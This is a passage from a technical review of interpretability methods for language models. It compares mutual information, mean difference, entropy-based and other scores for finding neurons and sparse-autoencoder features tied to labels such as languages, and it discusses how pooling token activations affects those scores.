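The score for a randomly chosen neuron looks high, but a probe that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.33 when a fifth of the examples are positive, as is typical in these data sets, and 0.67 when half are. Reporting the best layer also raises the score, since random choice gets several chances to find a good neuron. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that random neurons carry substantial information about most labels. A selected neuron should therefore beat a random one, not just guessing.

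MI's long runtime comes mostly from the nearest-neighbour estimator. If the 32 seconds cover 1,024 neurons and runtime scales linearly with the number of neurons, scoring every neuron of the largest model for one property would take about four and a half hours. MI computed from whether a neuron fires needs only two firing rates per neuron and would take about as long as computing the mean difference.

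### The neurons that the comparison left out

To save time, Gurnee and colleagues first filtered each layer down to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference for the given property, and applied all these methods only to those. The filter kept half of the 2,048 neurons per layer in the smallest model but only about 6% of the 16,384 in the largest, so MI was never computed for the other 94%.

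The filter favours the very neurons that mean difference would pick anyway. Three invented neurons show what it can remove, for a label with as many positive as negative examples:

| Neuron | Activation on positives | Activation on negatives | Mean difference | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 10 on 5% of them, otherwise 0 | 10 on 3% of them, otherwise 0 | 0.2 | 0.002 bits |
| Quiet | 0.1 on all | 0 on all | 0.1 | 1 bit |
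| Split | 0 on half, 2 on half | 1 on all | 0 | 1 bit |

The loud neuron barely predicts the label but ranks first on mean difference because its activations are large. The quiet neuron predicts the label perfectly. The F-statistic would rank the quiet neuron at the top because it accounts for the spread within each class, but neither the F-statistic nor MI can select a neuron that the filter has already discarded.

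The split neuron's class averages are equal and only the spread differs, so MI is the only one of the three scores that would detect it. Even without the filter, this experiment would not have shown that advantage, because it evaluated each ranking with a linear probe, and logistic regression on a single neuron with equal class averages sets the coefficient to zero.

Split neurons may be rare in Pythia because its neurons use the GELU activation function, whose output never falls below about −0.17. A Pythia neuron therefore cannot take a large positive value on one sort of French text and a large negative value on another. Many newer language models use SwiGLU neurons, which multiply two numbers computed from the input and can take large values of either sign. If such a neuron is strongly positive on some examples of a class and strongly negative on others, its average over the class can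 be near zero. The near-tie in Pythia is therefore only weak evidence that mean difference would do as well in those models.

Gurnee and colleagues recommend using a fast score to find promising neurons and layers, then a slower method to check them. This makes sense for someone who wants a linear detector. For someone who wants every neuron related to the label, MI on binned activations is a better first step, because the second step only checks the neurons that the first one selects.

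### Choosing the negative examples

Changing the score made a difference of a few hundredths, but the choice of negative examples can determine which property the search finds. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a search for neurons that respond to politicians. If the data contain only people's names, including some politicians', a neuron for political content in general scores as well as a neuron for politicians. If the negatives are random tokens, few of them are names, so a neuron for people in general scores nearly as well.

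Suppose that a model has a perfect neuron for each of the three properties, and that the two general ones fire on 1% of random tokens. Their MI with the label "politician", for equal numbers of positives and negatives, is then as follows:

| What the neuron fires on | Negatives: other people's names | Negatives: random tokens | Negatives: half other names, half political text without names |
|---|---|---|---|
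| Politicians' names | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| All political content | 1 bit | 0.96 bits | 0.31 bits |
| All people's names | 0 bits | 0.96 bits | 0.31 bits |

Only the mixed negatives clearly separate the politician neuron from both of the others. To build such a set, the researcher has to think of the rival properties beforehand. Gurnee and colleagues did so for several labels. For numerators in formulas, half the negatives were tokens in denominators and half were random. For verb tenses, all the negatives were verbs. For facts about people, they recorded activations only on surnames, because first names indicate a person's gender.

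Gurnee and colleagues' "athlete" neurons show what can happen when the data doesn't rule out rival explanations of what a neuron encodes. The data consisted of the names of athletes from five sports, and the search found neurons that fired on names from one sport but not the others. Gurnee and colleagues then averaged each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary. The neurons responded to words about their sport in general, including athletes' names, except for the hockey neuron, which seemed to be a neuron for Canada. Since every negative example was an athlete from another sport, the search could not distinguish a neuron for hockey players from one for hockey or for Canada.

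Closely matched negatives can also fail. Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that detect 21 two-word phrases, including "prime factors" and "social security". For each phrase they used 2,000 snippets ending in it, 4,000 that shared only its first word and 4,000 that shared only its second. Many neurons separated the phrase from these negatives almost perfectly. But when they ran the models on a much larger and more varied body of text, the same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

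A neuron that responds to several unrelated properties is called polysemantic. Reading a neuron's strongest activations isn't a reliable way to tell whether it is polysemantic. On a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest activations of the "prime factors" neuron were on German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who looked only at those 20 would have named the neuron after that string of letters.

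Polysemantic neurons can identify a phrase together even when none of them does so alone. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that all fired on "social security". Each also fired on many other sequences, sometimes more strongly than on the phrase, but these sequences mostly differed between the neurons. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other sequence the researchers observed. Ranking neurons one at a time on a broad sample of text would miss this.

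### Broader and narrower than the label

Precision and recall help show how a selected neuron differs from its label. A neuron that fires on nearly all positives but also on many negatives has high recall and low precision, and may represent something broader than the label. One that fires on few negatives but misses many positives may represent something narrower.

MI does not capture this distinction. For example, with equal numbers of positives and negatives, a broad neuron that fires on all the positives and half the negatives has the same MI, 0.31 bits, as a narrow neuron that fires on half the positives and no negatives. The broad neuron has 67% precision and 100% recall, while the narrow one has 100% precision and 50% recall. F1 separates them but is higher for the broad neuron (0.80 versus 0.67), although a researcher might well find the narrow one easier to interpret.

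In the largest Pythia model, Gurnee and colleagues examined a real example of each. When they searched for passive verbs, they found a neuron that fires on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles that modify nouns. When they searched for verbs, they found a neuron that fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. Neither neuron's activity matches a category in a standard grammar. They warn against assuming that a model divides language in ways people find convenient.

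Polysemanticity is a second possible cause of low precision. All the neurons Gurnee and colleagues found for two-word phrases had higher recall than precision. The only way to tell a broad neuron from a polysemantic one is to read its false alarms, and even then the distinction is partly a matter of judgement. They contrast a neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons, which share a meaning, with one that responds to dice and poetry, but admit that they have no objective test for shared meaning.

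Precision also depends on how common the label is in the data, so the neuron for paper titles could reach an F1 above 0.95 even though titles made up less than half of its activations on running text. Suppose a neuron fires on 98% of title tokens and 2% of all others. In a test set where 26% of examples are positive, the average for the group of data sets that included the one for titles, its precision is about 95% and its F1 is 0.96. In papers where titles make up 1.5% of the tokens, the same neuron's precision falls to 43%, because there are far more non-title tokens for each title token.

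A low score for the best single neuron is ambiguous too. If one neuron predicts "athlete" badly and eight predict it well, the model may spread the property over polysemantic neurons, or it may have a separate neuron for each sport. Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking which neurons fire together, since most athletes should activate only one sport neuron. This check fails for a property that is a combination of others. A model could represent a living female footballer with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for football, and all three would fire together.

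Larger models may also split a property across more neurons. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in program code, and shouting. The best single neuron in the larger model would then predict the capital-letters label less accurately, even though the model is better at language.

### How many neurons have one role

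Some Pythia neurons did seem to respond to only one property. In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for French text, for the programming language Go and for patent documents. They recorded these neurons on every token, which rules out a neuron that responds only to French nouns. In the smallest model, setting a French neuron to zero raised the model's loss on French text by 8% on average and hardly affected other text. In the largest model, the increase was 0.2%. They still did not treat this as proof, because a neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample.

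Newer work suggests that neurons in current models usually have a single role. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse-autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons control whether a verb agrees with its subject. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

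The two figures come from different models and use different definitions, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress. Cammarata says the share depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one accepts as "one thing". One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as a single role that grew by association, but a researcher who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *NeuronScope*, dividing each neuron's activations into groups by meaning. They report that this exposes roles that a single description misses.

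In November 2026 Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, the "experts". The researchers grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" according to which neurons caused them and which neurons used the result. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were genuinely polysemantic. Research agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.

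Random text is an easy set of negatives, for the same reason as in the search for politicians. An overly broad description, such as "politics" for a neuron that responds only to politicians, would still do well. Tigges and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing a removed neuron with the simulated values undid 73% of the recoverable damage.

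They also found that strong activations matter most. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated this test on 23 open models to find how many neurons each needs to keep the loss increase within 2.9%. Within each family of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. This limits how simple a large model's computation can be, but it does not contradict the claim about roles, which inneratom-ai had not yet tested. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that how interpretable neurons look depends on the text used to study them, as with the "prime factors"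 neuron and its German words.

If the Goodfire results hold up, a neuron that tops a ranking in a current model probably has a role that someone can describe, but that role may not be the label. For example, a search for hockey players turned up a neuron that clearly has one role, representing Canada. Errors like this are easier to find when neurons have single roles, because a few dozen strong activations on varied text may reveal the real role, but they are no less likely. In a model with a million neurons, the 2–4% of poles that nobody understands would still number 40,000 to 80,000, and all of them would be candidates in every search.

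Each neuron's positive and negative activations should get separate scores, since they can have different roles. Counting only strong activations as firing should make the role easier to recognise, but it makes the neuron look worse as a predictor, so the best threshold for naming a neuron is not the one that gives the highest MI. Tigges and colleagues place the strong range above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If strong positive activations occur on only 3% of tokens and French makes up 11% of the text, they can cover at most 27% of the French tokens, even if they occur only on French.

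Ranking neurons against labels of the input can also miss what a neuron contributes to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to answer "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons often fire on unrelated inputs but add two unrelated concepts to the model's computation at the same time in only about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. A search with the label "computer security" or "religion" could select the John neuron, but naming the neuron after either label would be wrong.

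Researchers can also choose neurons from descriptions instead of scores. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons for detecting harmful text by reading descriptions of what makes them fire and what they add to the output, without labelled examples. These neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labels.

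## Many classes: features that fire for all of them

Most of the searches in Pythia used a yes-or-no label, such as French or not French. When a label has many classes, a unit can fire for several of them or for all of them, and a single mutual information (MI) score doesn't show which. Language identification is a good test case because languages share scripts, words and grammar, so a unit can respond to more than one language in many ways. Suppose a researcher has equal numbers of texts in the ten languages that *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared: English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Thai.

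### One language against five

Take a unit that fires on every French text and on nothing else. Knowing the language settles whether the unit fires, so H(Z|Y) is zero. Since MI is symmetric, it then equals the unit's own entropy. The unit fires on a tenth of the texts, so

I(Z;Y) = H_b(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits.

A unit that fires on every text in five of the ten languages and on none in the other five fires half the time, so its mutual information with language is H_b(0.5) = 1 bit. Any five languages would give the same score, but exactly five of these ten use the Latin alphabet, so the unit might be responding to Latin letters.

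MI ranks the Latin-script unit higher because knowing whether it fires always narrows the candidates from ten languages to five. The French unit doesn't fire on nine texts out of ten, which rules out only French. The gap widens as classes are added. With 100 languages, a unit that fires for one language scores 0.08 bits, while a unit that fires for any fifty of them still scores 1 bit.

KL selectivity, the largest specific information a unit has for any one class, reverses the order. The French unit fires on every French text and no others, which is 10% of all texts, so its specific information is log₂(1/0.1) = 3.322 bits for French and log₂(1/0.9) = 0.152 bits for each other language. The weighted average, 0.1 × 3.322 + 0.9 × 0.152, equals the MI of 0.469 bits. The Latin-script unit has log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit of specific information for every language, so its KL selectivity is only 1 bit, compared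 with 3.322 for the French unit.

### Units that fire on every text

If the researcher records only whether a unit fires, any unit that fires at the same rate in all ten languages has an MI of zero, including one that fires on every text. Such a unit can still rank first if the researcher records the size of its activation.

Suppose a "text unit" fires on every text, with an activation of 3 on English, 2 on the other four languages in the Latin alphabet, and 1 on the remaining five. These three levels cover 10%, 40% and 50% of the texts, so the unit scores 1.36 bits, the entropy of that split. A unit scored only on whether it fires can get at most 1 bit, so the text unit ranks above every unit scored that way. Because its activation is largest on English, the researcher would probably call it an English unit.

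The differences in size can be small. If activations did not vary within a language, values of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 would give the same MI as values much further apart. Real activations do vary, which lowers the score, but a modest difference between languages can still be informative.

A general unit's activation can differ between languages for reasons unrelated to language identity. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) found that many sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features that fire consistently on a language seem to respond to punctuation, whitespace or symbol patterns. Chinese, Japanese and Thai are normally written without spaces between words, so a whitespace unit would have a lower average activation in those languages without representing any of them. The paper also found that, in Llama 3.1 8B, features not specific to any language fired across all five languages examined but had a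 notably higher average activation in English, as with the invented text unit.

A "foreign-language unit", which fires equally on everything except English, causes a different error. It has an MI of 0.469 bits and a KL selectivity of 3.32 bits, the same as a unit that fires only on English.

### Testing the remedies

The table gives several scores for these four units. The French, Latin-script and foreign-language units each fire at a single activation size. All scores except the firing rate are in bits.

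| | French unit | Latin-script unit | Text unit | Foreign-language unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on | French | five languages | all ten | all but English |
| MI, firing only | 0.47 | 1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| MI, with size | 0.47 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.47 |
| KL selectivity, with size | 3.32 (French) | 1 (all ten) | 3.32 (English) | 3.32 (English) |
| Highest one-versus-rest MI, with size | 0.47 (French) | 0.11 (all ten) | 0.47 (English) | 0.47 (English) |
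| Second-highest firing rate | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Entropy of firing rates | 0 | 2.32 | 3.32 | 3.17 |

One-versus-rest scoring ranks the units separately for each language, using a yes-or-no label for that language. It works for French, where the French unit scores 0.47 bits, the text unit 0.14 and the Latin-script unit 0.11. It fails for English, where the text unit and the foreign-language unit both get the maximum score, because the text unit fires most strongly on English and the foreign-language unit does not fire on it at all. Recording only whether a unit fires, and not how strongly, removes the text unit from the top of the English ranking but leaves the foreign-language unit there.

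The full list of specific information by class has the same limitation. The foreign-language unit has 3.32 bits for English and 0.15 for every other language, as an English unit would. The Latin-script unit has 1 bit for all ten languages, so the list doesn't show which five it fires on. The researcher also needs the firing rates.

The list does help when one class is easy to recognise, a case where Amjad and colleagues had noticed that KL selectivity works poorly. Suppose every unit in a layer is silent on Thai. One unit fires on half the texts in each of the other nine languages, and a second fires on 80% of French texts and 45% of the texts in the other eight. Both units have their highest specific information for Thai, at 0.86 and 0.84 bits. KL selectivity therefore ranks the first unit higher, although that unit cannot distinguish French from Spanish. The second unit is well ahead when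 the two are compared on French alone, with 0.39 bits against 0.01.

Limiting how often a unit may fire outside the class gives the right answer for all four units. If a unit may fire in other languages at no more than half the rate of its top language, only the French unit passes. But the result depends on the activation threshold for firing. At a threshold of 2.5, the text unit fires only on English, so it passes too.

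The last remedy is to compute the entropy of the firing rates. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced it as language activation probability entropy (LAPE). Let p_k be a unit's firing rate in language k. Dividing each rate by their sum gives shares q_k that add up to 1, and

LAPE = −Σ q_k log q_k.

A low value means that the unit fires mostly in a few languages. If the languages are equally common, q_k is also the probability that a text is in language k given that the unit fires, so LAPE is H(Y|Z=1), the uncertainty about the language that remains when the unit fires. MI also includes the information gained when the unit doesn't fire, which is why the Latin-script unit ranks first by MI and the French unit ranks first by LAPE.

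LAPE ignores how often a unit is silent, so a unit that fires on one French text in a thousand and on nothing else has a LAPE of zero, the best possible value. The method therefore needs a minimum firing rate. A low LAPE also doesn't guarantee that a unit is specific to one language, since a unit that fires equally on two languages and no others scores only 1 bit.

None of these remedies corrects for a poor choice of languages. If French were the only language in the set written in the Latin alphabet, the Latin-script unit would pass every test as a French unit. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, point out that LAPE depends on the set of languages. They propose ranking neurons by how often their activation in the target language exceeds a high percentile. This ranking removes the dependence by ignoring the other languages,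 so units that are just as active in every language can still rank near the top.

### Entropy selection in language models

Tang and colleagues used LAPE on several language models, including the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. They recorded each neuron's firing on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages, and kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. Each selected neuron also had to fire on more than 51.5% of tokens in at least one language. This left about 23,000 neurons, some assigned to more than one language. English had only 836, while each of the other six languages had between 4,980 and 6,154.

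They then set one language's neurons to zero and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. It rose mainly for that language. When they used a variant of LAPE based on average activation instead of firing rate, removing the Indonesian neurons also damaged the model's Spanish. This fits the problem with the text unit, since an average mixes how often a unit fires with how strongly it fires.

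The effect was less specific when the model had to write answers. GPT-4 graded LLaMA-2's answers from 1 to 10, before and after Tang and colleagues removed each language's neurons. The changes in the average grade were as follows:

| Neurons removed | Change in that language | Largest change in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −1.84 | −0.63 (French) |
| French | −1.69 | −1.22 (Spanish) |
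| Spanish | −1.50 | −1.62 (French) |
| Vietnamese | −0.96 | −1.02 (Spanish) |
| Indonesian | −1.32 | −1.09 (French) |
| Japanese | −1.02 | −1.09 (Chinese) |

In three of the six cases, another language lost slightly more than the one the neurons were named after. Some of this comes from neurons that belong to two languages. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons overlapped, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the characters the languages share.

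*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa et al., 2025) adapted LAPE to SAE features. LAPE's filter had to change because SAE features fire so rarely that the 95th percentile of their firing rates was only 0.07%. The new version, SAE-LAPE, requires a feature to fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in some language. It then assigns the feature to every language in which its firing rate is at least half its highest rate. Of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, 540 were assigned to only one of 15 languages and 503 to two or more.

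Suppressing the features specific to a language mostly raised perplexity in that language, except in English. Andrylie and colleagues also built a classifier that counts how many of each language's features fire on a text. It did slightly worse than fastText, a standard tool for identifying languages.

Even with the cap at half the highest rate, a feature could count as French-specific while firing on every French token and just under half the tokens in each of the other 14 languages. Only about an eighth of its firings would then be on French. Andrylie and colleagues found a "Turkish" feature that also responds to verb endings common in Romance languages, and a "Japanese" one that activates strongly on parts of Bulgarian words. These features may help tell languages apart, but their names leave out part of what activates them.

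Deng and colleagues used mean difference as a one-versus-rest score, comparing each language with the other nine. The score has the correct sign, since the foreign-language unit scores below zero for English, but it still favours features with large activations.

When Deng and colleagues ablated each language's top two features, the model's loss rose far more in that language than in the others. French was a partial exception, because ablating its features also affected Spanish. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the second-ranked French feature, which was also one of the top two for Spanish in six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

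LangFIR, a method from Wong and colleagues, selects features for a language without comparing it to other languages. It collects the features that fire in all 100 sentences of a sample in the target language, then discards those that also fire in all 100 sequences of random tokens. The second step removed nearly all the candidates and usually left fewer than five features per language. It would remove the text unit, and probably the Latin-script unit too, since a long random sequence will almost certainly contain some Latin letters. It would not remove a unit that responds to any coherent sentence but not to random tokens.

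For Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese, the strongest remaining feature barely activated on the other languages in the test. Spanish would have been a harder comparison for Portuguese, because it is closer to Portuguese than any of the languages tested. Ablating the top two features raised the loss only in the target language.

English was again the exception. Its features were weak, and removing them hardly changed the loss. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model mixes English with general concepts. The filter could also be responsible. It draws its random tokens from a vocabulary where English words and word fragments are common, so a true English feature might fire on the random sequences and be discarded.

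### Language or script?

None of these tests shows what property of a language a unit responds to. A unit that fires only on Hindi among the languages tested could be responding to Hindi grammar or to Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi.

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) separated script from language by transliterating sentences into the Latin alphabet, which changed only the script. They ran LAPE separately on the original and romanised text, then compared the selected units using Jaccard similarity, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. For languages normally written in other scripts, the similarity was typically below 0.3, for both neurons and SAE features. The units selected for romanised text also had close to zero overlap with the English units, so romanising Hindi, for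 example, did not simply lead LAPE to select the English units.

Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect. For Chinese, Japanese, Thai and other languages with distinctive scripts, the similarity between the units for normal and shuffled text often exceeded 0.7. A "Thai unit" chosen by LAPE is therefore more likely to respond to Thai characters or words than to Thai syntax.

Low overlap between two selected sets can exaggerate the change, because a unit drops out of a set even if its firing rate falls just below the cutoff. Measuring how strongly the original Hindi units fire on romanised Hindi would show how much their activity changed. Unfamiliarity with romanised text is a less likely explanation for the low overlap, since the pattern persisted in larger models that could translate such text fairly well.

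Some language features also respond to context. Deng and colleagues put French and Korean nouns after the beginning of a Spanish sentence. The Spanish feature became more active on those nouns than when they stood alone, and the French and Korean features became less active. The Korean noun was in Korean script, so the current token's script can't fully explain the Spanish feature's activity. But the feature might be responding to the script or vocabulary of the preceding words, so the experiment doesn't show that it represents Spanish itself.

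Mondal and colleagues tested whether a language's neurons help a model perform tasks in that language. They trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on tasks in English, then tested them in other languages while overwriting the neurons that LAPE had selected for each language. None of the replacement values reliably improved performance.

Setting the neurons to zero substantially lowered performance on one of their two tasks, although they conclude that it doesn't degrade performance significantly. In Llama 3.1, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell by at most 1.5 points. In question answering, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese. The neurons may matter for producing an answer in the target language, which question answering requires but the first task, a choice between labels, does not.

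### Shared does not mean unimportant

A search for language units should reject the text unit, but the model may depend on it more than on any language-specific unit. Sharing a unit across languages lets a model use the same computation for all of them. Amjad and colleagues describe a similar result in a digit classifier, where neurons for general features affected overall accuracy more than neurons for one class.

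In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) gave language models the same inputs in ten languages and sorted the neurons by whether they fired for all ten, some, one or none. Disabling the neurons that fired for all ten lowered performance on later tasks by up to 91.6%. This is the effect of disabling the whole group, so it doesn't show how much a typical shared neuron contributes.

Whether a neuron was shared also varied from one input to the next. Wang and colleagues looked only at the last token of each input. On a test of factual knowledge, almost no neuron stayed in the same category across all examples. A neuron could fire for all ten translations of one question and for only a few translations of the next. LAPE averages over many tokens, so it doesn't show this variation.

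Suppressing the SAE features that Andrylie and colleagues found to be shared by all 15 languages had a more modest effect. At the strongest setting they report, it raised perplexity in every language, by 10% in English and up to 26% in Bulgarian. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) reports that deactivating a language's specific neurons together with units shared by only some languages hurt performance in that language more than deactivating the specific neurons alone. A search that keeps only units specific to a single language can therefore miss much of what the model uses for that language.

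Firing for every class is not evidence that a feature is important, either. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features that start a translation. They ran the same search on four combinations of source, target and instruction language, and found 22 features in Gemma 2 and 22 in Gemma 3 that came up in all four. They then doubled each feature's activation or set it to zero, and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality.

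In each model, only one feature clearly improved translations when amplified and worsened them when removed. Doubling the Gemma 2 feature raised the score in all 23 language combinations tested, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. Nguyen and colleagues describe the effects of the other 21 features in each model as small, inconsistent or opposite to what they expected.

That criterion finds a switch for translation, but it can overlook other features the model depends on. Removing feature 273 in layer 12 of Gemma 3 lowered the score by 10 to 20 points in all four original combinations, several times more than removing the selected feature did. Amplifying feature 273 also lowered the score, so it didn't qualify as a switch. It might do something general that any fluent output requires.

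### Training features to match the classes

All these methods label the features of an already trained SAE. ClasSAE (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the class labels during training and lets a feature belong to several classes.

Alongside the usual SAE, it learns a table M with a row for each feature and a column for each class. An entry M_ic near 1 means that feature i "claims" class c, and an entry near 0 means that it doesn't. The researcher sets the total number of claims, and training divides them among the features. A specialist might get a budget of one claim and a shared feature a budget of twelve. For an example on which k features are active, the score of class c is the average claim of those features:

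s_c = (1/k) Σ M_ic, summed over the active features.

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and a high score for the correct class relative to the other classes. It adjusts both the table and the features, so the features become more closely aligned with the classes. The score uses only whether each feature is active, so the text unit's larger activation on English can't give it an English label.

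Stępień and colleagues prove that, for a simplified version of this training, the best table follows a rule based on pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of P(fires|c)/P(fires). Feature i claims class c if

log [P(fires|c)/P(fires)] > log t − log P(fires),

where t is the same for every feature. But −log P(fires) appears on both sides and cancels, leaving P(fires|c) > t. A feature therefore claims every class in which it fires often enough, however often it fires elsewhere.

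In the ten-language example, the French unit would be labelled with one language, the Latin-script unit with five, the foreign-language unit with nine and the text unit with all ten. All 25 associations are correct, but a table limited to ten would have to leave out 15 of them, and the rule would not favour the French unit's association over the others.

Stępień and colleagues tested ClasSAE on images instead of languages. They used activations from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each SAE had 16,384 features and a budget set to an average of 40 classes per feature. Most of their comparisons covered three versions of ClasSAE that enforce sparsity in different ways.

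The learned tables largely matched tables estimated from new images. Stępień and colleagues compared each feature's learned row with one estimated separately from validation images, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two rows have the same pattern. The average was 0.82 to 0.85 for the three versions, compared with 0.56 for the best ordinary SAE with a table computed after training. When they shuffled the class labels during training, the average fell to 0.02.

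The gain in classification was smaller. Choosing the class with the highest score was correct for 75% to 80% of images, depending on the version of ClasSAE, compared with 76% for an ordinary SAE with a table added afterwards. The main version of ClasSAE also reconstructed CLIP's activations less well, explaining 93.4% of the variance, compared with 97.3% for the ordinary SAE with the same sparsity rule. With shuffled labels, ClasSAE explained 97.7%, so the loss came from fitting the real classes rather than from the added machinery.

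To test whether the features allow precise edits, they removed the features most associated with a class and compared the effect on a probe for that class with the effect on probes for other classes. A higher score means the effect was more selective.

| Features removed | ClasSAE, three versions | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 600 | 0.47 to 0.52 | 0.43 |

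ClasSAE does badly when only 20 features are removed because it spreads each class over many features. With 16,384 features, 40 claims per feature and 1,000 classes, each class has about 655 claims on average. Most of the budget must also go to features that serve several classes. ClasSAE is therefore better suited to removing a whole class than to finding the one feature that stands for it.

An ordinary SAE is trained without class labels, so a feature that matches a class is some evidence of structure already present in the model's activations. ClasSAE rewards such matches, so a clean "Siamese cat" feature may be selective partly because of that reward. The feature shows that CLIP's activations contain enough information to separate the class, which a probe could also show, but not that CLIP itself has a unit for Siamese cats.

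## From tokens to texts: mean, sum and maximum

A label such as "French" or "toxic" applies to a whole text, but a unit in a language model has a separate activation on every token. Before scoring the unit, a researcher has to decide how to combine these activations into a single response to the text. In the searches for language units, Tang and colleagues counted the tokens on which a neuron fired, whereas Wong and colleagues kept features that fired on at least one token in every sentence of a sample, and a unit that meets one of these criteria can fail the other.

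Pooling reduces a unit's token activations to one value per text. The usual choices are the mean, the sum, the maximum and the activation on the last token. Four invented texts show how they differ:

| Text | Unit's activation | Mean | Sum | Maximum | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 100 tokens | 10 on one token in the middle | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B, 100 tokens | 0.1 on every token | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
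| C, 100 tokens | 10 on twenty tokens, not the last | 2 | 200 | 10 | 0 |
| D, 1,000 tokens | 10 on ten tokens, not the last | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 0 |

Texts A and B have the same mean and the same sum, although A contains a single strong event and B only a faint background. The maximum distinguishes them, but it is identical for A, C and D because it does not depend on how often the unit fires. The sum is ten times larger for D than for A only because D is ten times longer.

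### What each choice keeps

The mean measures how much of a text a unit responds to. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand tested this in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), using probes for environmental, social and governance topics in company reports. They built ten-sentence paragraphs in which a known number of sentences concerned the topic, then checked whether a probe's score rose with that number. The rank correlation was 0.82 to 0.93 with mean pooling, depending on the model and topic, and 0.61 to 0.89 with whichever pooling method had classified single sentences best.

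Hazenoot and colleagues found that no pooling method was always best for deciding whether a single sentence concerned the topic. On Qwen-3-8B, the last token gave the highest accuracy for environmental sentences (95.1%, against 95.0% for the maximum and 94.2% for the mean), while the maximum gave the highest for social ones (92.2%, against 91.1% for the mean and 90.3% for the last token). Because sentences are short, averaging does little to dilute a unit's activation. But in a long letter with one threatening line, a unit that fires only on the threat would have a mean close to zero.

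Summing a feature's activations across a text's tokens keeps repeated weak evidence, which helps in document search. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on models built for document search, then treated each feature as a word and its summed activation as a kind of word count. Taking the maximum instead made search slightly but consistently worse. They suggest this is because the maximum discards the weaker repeat activations.

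Summing works there partly because the ranking formula, BM25, corrects for length. If f is the feature's weight in a document (in this case usually the square root of its summed activation), the document's score for that feature is proportional to

f(k₁ + 1) / [f + k₁(1 − b + b × length / average length)].

The constant k₁ sets how quickly extra occurrences stop mattering, and b sets the strength of the length correction, from none at 0 to full at 1. A mutual information (MI) score computed on raw sums has no length correction.

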